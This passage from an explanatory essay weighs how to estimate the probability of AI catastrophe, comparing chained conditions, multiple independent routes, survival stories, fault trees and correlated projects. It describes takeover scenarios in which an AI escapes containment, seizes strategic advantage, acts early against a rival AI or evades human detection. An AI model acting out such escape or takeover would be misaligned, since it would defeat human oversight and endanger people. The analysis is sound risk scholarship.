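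Harms also attacked the blogger's 60% estimate for a shutdown. He argued that the AI would have to do something frightening, and that people would then have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. Giving each step an 80% chance and multiplying them yields 33%, which would raise the blogger's total to about 4.4%. But Harms was using a method he distrusts, and his five steps are surely connected, since people who have united and won a fight against an AI are more likely to ban it. His criticism shows that the 60% needs more support, but not that 33% is a better figure.

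A chain of conditions can overstate danger as well as understate it, because it biases the estimate against whichever outcome needs a long list of successes. Harms gives an example in which someone assigns humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds like a sensible default. That implies a 63% chance of disaster over the century.

Harms would ask only whether people will build superintelligence and whether things will be fine if they do. This avoids double counting, but the second question then contains nearly everything in dispute, and a reader can't see which part of the answer most affects the estimate. He also thinks anyone who puts the danger below 5%, if superintelligence is built, is overconfident or uninformed. A commenter on his post, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, pointed out that the median estimate in a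 large survey of AI experts was 5%, not far from the figure from the blogger Harms was criticizing.

The choice of method can matter more than new evidence. Liam Robins put his estimate at 3.38% in 2025 and raised it in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why* (2026). Both times, he used a list of eleven claims, any one of which would undermine the case for disaster, and multiplied the probabilities that each was false, which gave 37.5% and then 42.2%. A product of 42% from eleven factors means that they averaged about 92%, so a long list can still produce a high probability if each factor is high enough.

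Robins then adjusted the result for what others thought. In 2025 he cut it to less than a tenth of its value, based on various outside considerations. In 2026 he dropped most of them and took a weighted average of his own figure and one from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. His figure got 40% of the weight, and the superforecasters' 0.88% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 got 60%. Applying this average to his old 37.5% would have given about 15.5%, so the change of method accounts for roughly 12 of the 14 points by which his estimate rose. He calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary, and the superforecasters were predicting something slightly different, the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

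### What a low number means for policy

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) argued in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* that fear of a very improbable disaster shouldn't delay the benefits of AI. He accepted that people could probably do little about a superintelligence that had formed the goal of wiping out humanity, but he thought Bostrom had not shown that progress in AI was likely to produce one. In terms of the chain, Agar accepted that a late condition was probable but not that an earlier one was.

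Agar's main reason was that there are good grounds for expecting some unsolved problems to be solved. In 2016 nobody could say exactly how to build a much better battery for electric cars, but engineers knew roughly where the improvement would come from. There are no similar grounds for expecting anyone to fetch a live Tyrannosaurus from the past, because no existing technology provides a starting point. Agar thought controlling AI was more like the battery problem. He expected AI to become capable of acting in the world gradually, which would give people time to make it friendly. He also expected the solution to come from AI research itself, so slowing the research would delay the solution.

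AI agents have arrived gradually, and Robins finds hope in the past year's non-catastrophic incidents because people have noticed them and begun to respond. The battery comparison is less reassuring, because people who lose control of a superintelligence may not get to try again, as an engineer can when a battery fails.

Agar gave no figure for "very improbable", and the argument depends on one. Let $p$ be the probability of catastrophe if people build the technology, $B$ the benefit if all goes well and $L$ the loss if it doesn't. On a simple weighing of gains against losses, building it is worthwhile only if

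$$(1-p)B > pL, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If extinction is a hundred times as bad as the benefit is good, $p$ must be below about 1%, so a risk of one in a million is acceptable but 3% is too high. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies a more elaborate version of this test to an imaginary planner who wants the best for society. The planner has a realistic aversion to risk, discounts the future by 3% a year, and expects AI to raise economic growth to 30% a year, yet accepts a one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of 2.6%, which he considered alarming, is about nine times that limit.

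Somebody deciding whether to build human-level AI needs to know how likely catastrophe is if the attempt succeeds, so this calculation should leave out Winfield's first condition, that the attempt succeeds. In the illustration where every condition has a probability of 0.5, leaving it out raises the probability of catastrophe from 3.1% to 6.3%. Most of Winfield's detailed reasons concerned that first condition, so they are stronger evidence that the danger is distant than that building human-level AI would be safe.

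Even a high probability of catastrophe leaves open whether to develop superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Everyone now alive will die without a great medical advance, which superintelligence might provide, so he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting for their sake. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the push to accelerate AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's analysis deliberately leaves out the aim of reducing existential risk for its own sake. Someone who also gives weight to the generations that extinction would prevent could accept every probability in his paper and still oppose developing superintelligence.

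## The reply that there are many routes to catastrophe

If one of Winfield's conditions fails, his chain can't end in catastrophe, but AI might still cause one in some other way. This is the usual reply to conjunctive arguments about AI, and it is a disjunctive argument. Any one of several routes would be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe is at least as likely as the most likely route. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the idea to prevention. Blocking an essential step lowers the risk from the route that contains it, but a claim about the total risk requires examining the other routes too.

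Suppose the routes are independent, meaning that whether one of them leads to catastrophe has no bearing on whether the others do. The probability that at least one does is then

$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

Each bracket is the chance that one route doesn't lead to catastrophe, and the product of the brackets is the chance that none does. Winfield's chain came to about 3% when each condition had a probability of 0.5. Five independent routes at 3% each give $1 - 0.97^5$, or 14%. So someone could agree that his chain is improbable and still estimate a total risk more than four times as high.

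### Routes that skip some of the conditions

The researcher Kaj Sotala set out a range of such routes in a 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. In the usual story, a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Sotala agreed with critics that this story depends on many details all being true. In his summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, he also wrote that people who concentrate on this story may miss other dangers.

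Bostrom's scenario involves a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". Sotala began by adding a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to put human society at risk of a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. An AI might use such an advantage early, even with a poor chance of success, if it expected a rival AI to act first.

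To cause a catastrophe, an AI would need what Sotala calls crucial capabilities, such as skill at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people, but it wouldn't need to be superintelligent. He points out that someone with ordinary human intelligence could already start a world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal. How much skill is dangerous depends on the world's defences. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) goes further and argues that an AI could threaten humanity's existence without being human-level, general or superintelligent.

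An AI may not have to escape, either. Its owners could release it to make money or commit crimes, or because they thought it deserved freedom or were confident it was safe. Somebody close to death might release one in desperation. In another of Sotala's cases, the AI officially only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong and no employee wants to risk their job by ignoring it.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a route to catastrophe that needs no takeover. She contrasts decisive catastrophes, which are sudden and usually involve a superintelligence, with accumulative ones, in which AI causes many smaller harms over a long period, such as misinformation, loss of privacy, and political and economic instability. These harms interact and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh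 compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

| Route | Winfield's conditions it skips | What it needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| A self-improving AI escapes and takes over | None, except perhaps full self-understanding | Nothing further |
| AIs with a few dangerous abilities attack early | The first four | A dangerous ability, and a reason to use it before a rival acts |
| People gradually hand decisions over to AIs | Self-understanding and superintelligence | Dependence so deep that nobody wants to reverse it |
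| A company follows its AI adviser into dominance | Self-understanding and superintelligence | A company too powerful for society to stop |
| Smaller harms accumulate | The first four | A weakened society, a shock and no recovery |

All of these routes keep some form of Winfield's fifth condition, because people have to fail to stop the harm in time. The accumulative route changes that condition the most, since there is no single machine to unplug. It also challenges Winfield's separation of existential risk from the harms that do worry him, such as fake media and interference in elections. If Kasirzadeh is right, those harms could themselves end in an existential catastrophe.

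But avoiding Winfield's conditions doesn't make a route likely. Kasirzadeh's route also depends on a chain of conditions: the harms must build on one another, society must fail to repair the damage, and the final collapse must be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the last step is demanding because people live in many places and circumstances, and some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster.

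The routes also lead to different outcomes. A disaster that kills ten million people isn't extinction, so its probability doesn't count toward the total for extinction. Sotala suggests that a smaller catastrophe could lead to extinction by throwing institutions into such disorder that they fail to control the next dangerous AI. An estimate of the probability of extinction has to include the chance of this happening.

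### What survival requires

In 2022 Nate Soares set out a longer version of his argument that survival itself depends on a chain of conditions. He said that ruin was the default and survival the narrow target, in reply to people who thought he believed the opposite. For humanity to survive, he argued, a leading organisation must have a workable plan for using advanced AI to prevent disaster, and enough time to carry it out. It must also be able to tell real solutions from false ones and keep its technology from leaking. Researchers must solve the technical problem of making AI safe and foresee every deadly difficulty. Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

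If survival requires A, B and C, failing at any one of them is enough for catastrophe, so each requirement adds a route to disaster. But this argument is open to the same multiple-stage objection as Carlsmith's chain, as Soares himself pointed out. He accepted that his requirements were correlated, because a world competent enough to meet one would probably meet others, and that humanity's chance of survival was therefore higher than the product of the requirements' separate probabilities.

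The correlation can matter a great deal, as in the example of the careful and careless worlds. Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity handles AI competently and meets each of three requirements with a probability of 90%, and that otherwise it meets each with a probability of 10%. Multiplying the overall probabilities as if the requirements were independent gives a 1.8% chance of survival, but the correct figure is about 15%. Soares's pessimism thus depends less on the length of his list than on his low opinion of human competence, which he supports by citing governments' handling of COVID-19. He also admitted that some requirements can replace others, since a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination. In his list, he also takes for granted that a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, which is disputed.

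Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, make survival the disjunctive side. They describe four ways for humanity to survive:

1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
4. People reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

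Any one of these four stories is enough to prevent catastrophe, so catastrophe requires all four to fail. That requirement has the same form as Winfield's chain, and several of his doubts fit into it. His view that human-level AI is very far off supports the first story, and his remark about machines "designed by humans, for humans" supports the third.

To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the conditional chances of failure, as Bentham's Bulldog did. If each of the four stories has a 50% chance of success, the risk is 6.25%. At 90% the risk is 0.01%, and at 10% it is 66%. They conclude that the risk is 5% or more on fairly conservative estimates. They consider a period of a few thousand years, and small chances of a failure in oversight add up over that time, which makes the fourth story especially hard to believe.

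The philosopher Leonard Dung replied that the list may leave out ways to survive. For example, many superhuman AIs might exist and prevent one another from taking control. An estimate of the risk that overlooks such possibilities will be too high, just as an estimate based on particular disasters will be too low if it overlooks other disasters. Dung recommends using both methods, taking the estimate from disasters as a lower bound on the risk and the estimate from survival stories as an upper bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

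Carlsmith's 5.1% and the 6.25% above don't form a narrow range of this kind, although they are close. Carlsmith was estimating the risk by 2070, while the 6.25% comes from an illustration that covers thousands of years.

In their response to Dung, Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add a fifth story about competing AIs. They also accepted that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but doubted that it overestimates the risk by much. Someone who lists the obvious reasons a friend might miss a party, they said, can estimate the chance of attendance fairly well, because the friend is unlikely to stay away for any other reason. This defence matters because an upper bound can't show that the risk is *at least* 5% unless the list of survival stories is nearly complete. But there is much less reason to trust a list of the ways a civilisation might survive superintelligence, because nobody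 has seen one live alongside it, whereas people have often seen friends miss parties.

### Routes with something in common

If five routes to catastrophe each have a 3% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 14%. That chance is only 3% if the five always happen together, and 15% if no two can happen together, so assuming independence gives almost the highest possible figure.

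Most of Sotala's routes need a powerful AI whose goals conflict with what people want. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such an AI will exist, and that each of five routes then has a separate 30% chance of succeeding. The probability of catastrophe is

$$0.2 \times (1 - 0.7^5) = 0.17$$

Each route has an overall probability of 6%. For five routes, the formula for independent risks gives 27%, but the total can't exceed 20% because none of the routes is possible without the AI. For twenty routes, the formula gives 71%, but the correct answer is just under 20%.

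A route that doesn't share the condition adds more to the total. In this example, a sixth route with an overall probability of 6% raises it by one percentage point if the route also needs the misaligned AI, and by five if it is unrelated. So Kasirzadeh's route could matter even to someone who thinks it is no more likely than any of Sotala's.

The list can look longer than it is. Sotala distinguishes two levels of strategic advantage, four broad sources of capability, three ways to gain autonomy, and cases with one AI or several. That makes 48 combinations, but not 48 separate chances of disaster. In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala noted that his routes to a decisive advantage could overlap, since an AI that had gained power gradually might later find a way to make itself far more powerful.

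Winfield can also use shared conditions to answer part of the reply. If human-level AI were centuries away, every route that needed it would be closed for centuries, however many there were. His answer wouldn't cover AIs with a few dangerous abilities, or harm that accumulates from systems people already use.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models of AI risk assume their inputs are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Checking it is laborious, because a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated and one with ten inputs has forty-five. Countermeasures also link the routes to catastrophe, since blocking one can make another more likely. For example, restricting access to powerful AI may reduce misuse but concentrate power in fewer hands, a trade-off that *It's 2030 and we fucked up.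 How did it happen?* (2026) describes.

People also tend to think an outcome more probable when somebody spells out the ways it could happen, an effect psychologists call unpacking. For instance, people's separate estimates for deaths from heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes tend to add up to more than their estimate for natural causes as a whole. A long list of AI disasters may raise a reader's estimate of the risk in the same way without offering any new evidence, and a long list of ways to survive may lower it. Leaving possibilities out doesn't solve the problem, because people easily forget the ones nobody mentions.

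### Putting both forms in one model

The same event can be described as conjunctive or disjunctive. Suppose there are two AI companies, and catastrophe happens if either builds a dangerous AI and the world's safeguards fail. Equivalently, catastrophe happens if the first company builds one and the safeguards fail, or the second builds one and the safeguards fail. A commenter on *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* called the choice a false dichotomy for this reason. The wording doesn't change the probability, though the second version makes it easier to forget that both routes depend on the same safeguards.

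Engineers use fault trees to map such structures. A fault tree starts with the disaster at the top and works down through its possible causes. An AND gate means every cause beneath it must occur, and an OR gate means one is enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind, on nuclear reactors, in 1975.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a superintelligence that seizes control through self-improvement. Six conditions sit beneath AND gates near the top:

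- Self-improvement can produce superintelligence.
- People build an AI capable of starting the process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from causing harm.

This looks much like Winfield's chain, but the tree has alternatives beneath these steps. The AI that starts the process could be a copy of a human brain or a new design. One of the new designs specializes in AI research and is worse than people at most other things, so even a tree built around superintelligence does not require human-level AI at the start.

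Alternatives low in the tree have a limited effect. Suppose the other five conditions each have a probability of 0.5, given the earlier ones, and one design has a 40% chance of working. The total probability is 1.25%. Three independent designs with the same chance raise the probability of getting a suitable AI to 78% and the total to 2.5%. More designs can't raise the total above 3.1%, because the other conditions still have to hold. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes this kind of argument. It lists advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, that could each let an AI quickly outperform people at science. That strongly supports one condition but doesn't affect the others. Kasirzadeh's route would join the tree at the top, through an OR gate, so it could raise the total above 3.1%.

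Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought many of the values too uncertain. They were also unsure of some gates, which they marked "AND/OR?". The choice of gate can change the result considerably, as it does in their account of containment. They first write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* the confinement of the resulting superintelligence fails, but then restate this as requiring both failures. If each failure has an independent probability of 50%, the probability that containment fails is 75% under the first version and 25% under the second.

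### One project and many

One reader of Soares's argument suggested that any single AI project would cause catastrophe only if several things all happened, but that it would take only one such project. For the first project to cause catastrophe, its AI would need a reason to take over (35%), its developers would have to fail to make it safe (25%), it would need access to real-world resources (75%), and it would have to be powerful enough to succeed (80%). Multiplying these probabilities gives 5.25%. But people will probably build many such AIs, each of which could cause catastrophe, and the reader put the total risk at about 25%.

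If each of 100 independent projects has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 63%, the same as for a 1% risk in each of Harms's hundred years. Winfield's chain concerns whether a catastrophe ever happens, so all five of his conditions need to hold only once, even if that is improbable for any particular machine.

The projects are unlikely to be independent, though. AI companies use similar methods, hire from the same pool of researchers and learn from one another's mistakes. In the extreme case, where a single hidden flaw affects either every project or none, the total risk from 100 projects is still 1%. Developers may also improve with practice. If each project is 5% less risky than the one before, starting from 1%, the total risk for 100 projects is 18%. The 25% estimate relies on both shared flaws and improvement with practice. Five or six independent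 projects, each as risky as the first in that estimate, would produce about the same total.

Experience might not carry over, however, because later AIs will be more capable. Cappelen and colleagues expect periods in which a new ability appears before anyone has a way to control it, so the hundredth project might be riskier than the first. The series of projects might also end early. Barrett and Baum consider whether a safe AI might prevent later ones from gaining power. If it did, only the projects before it would add to the risk.
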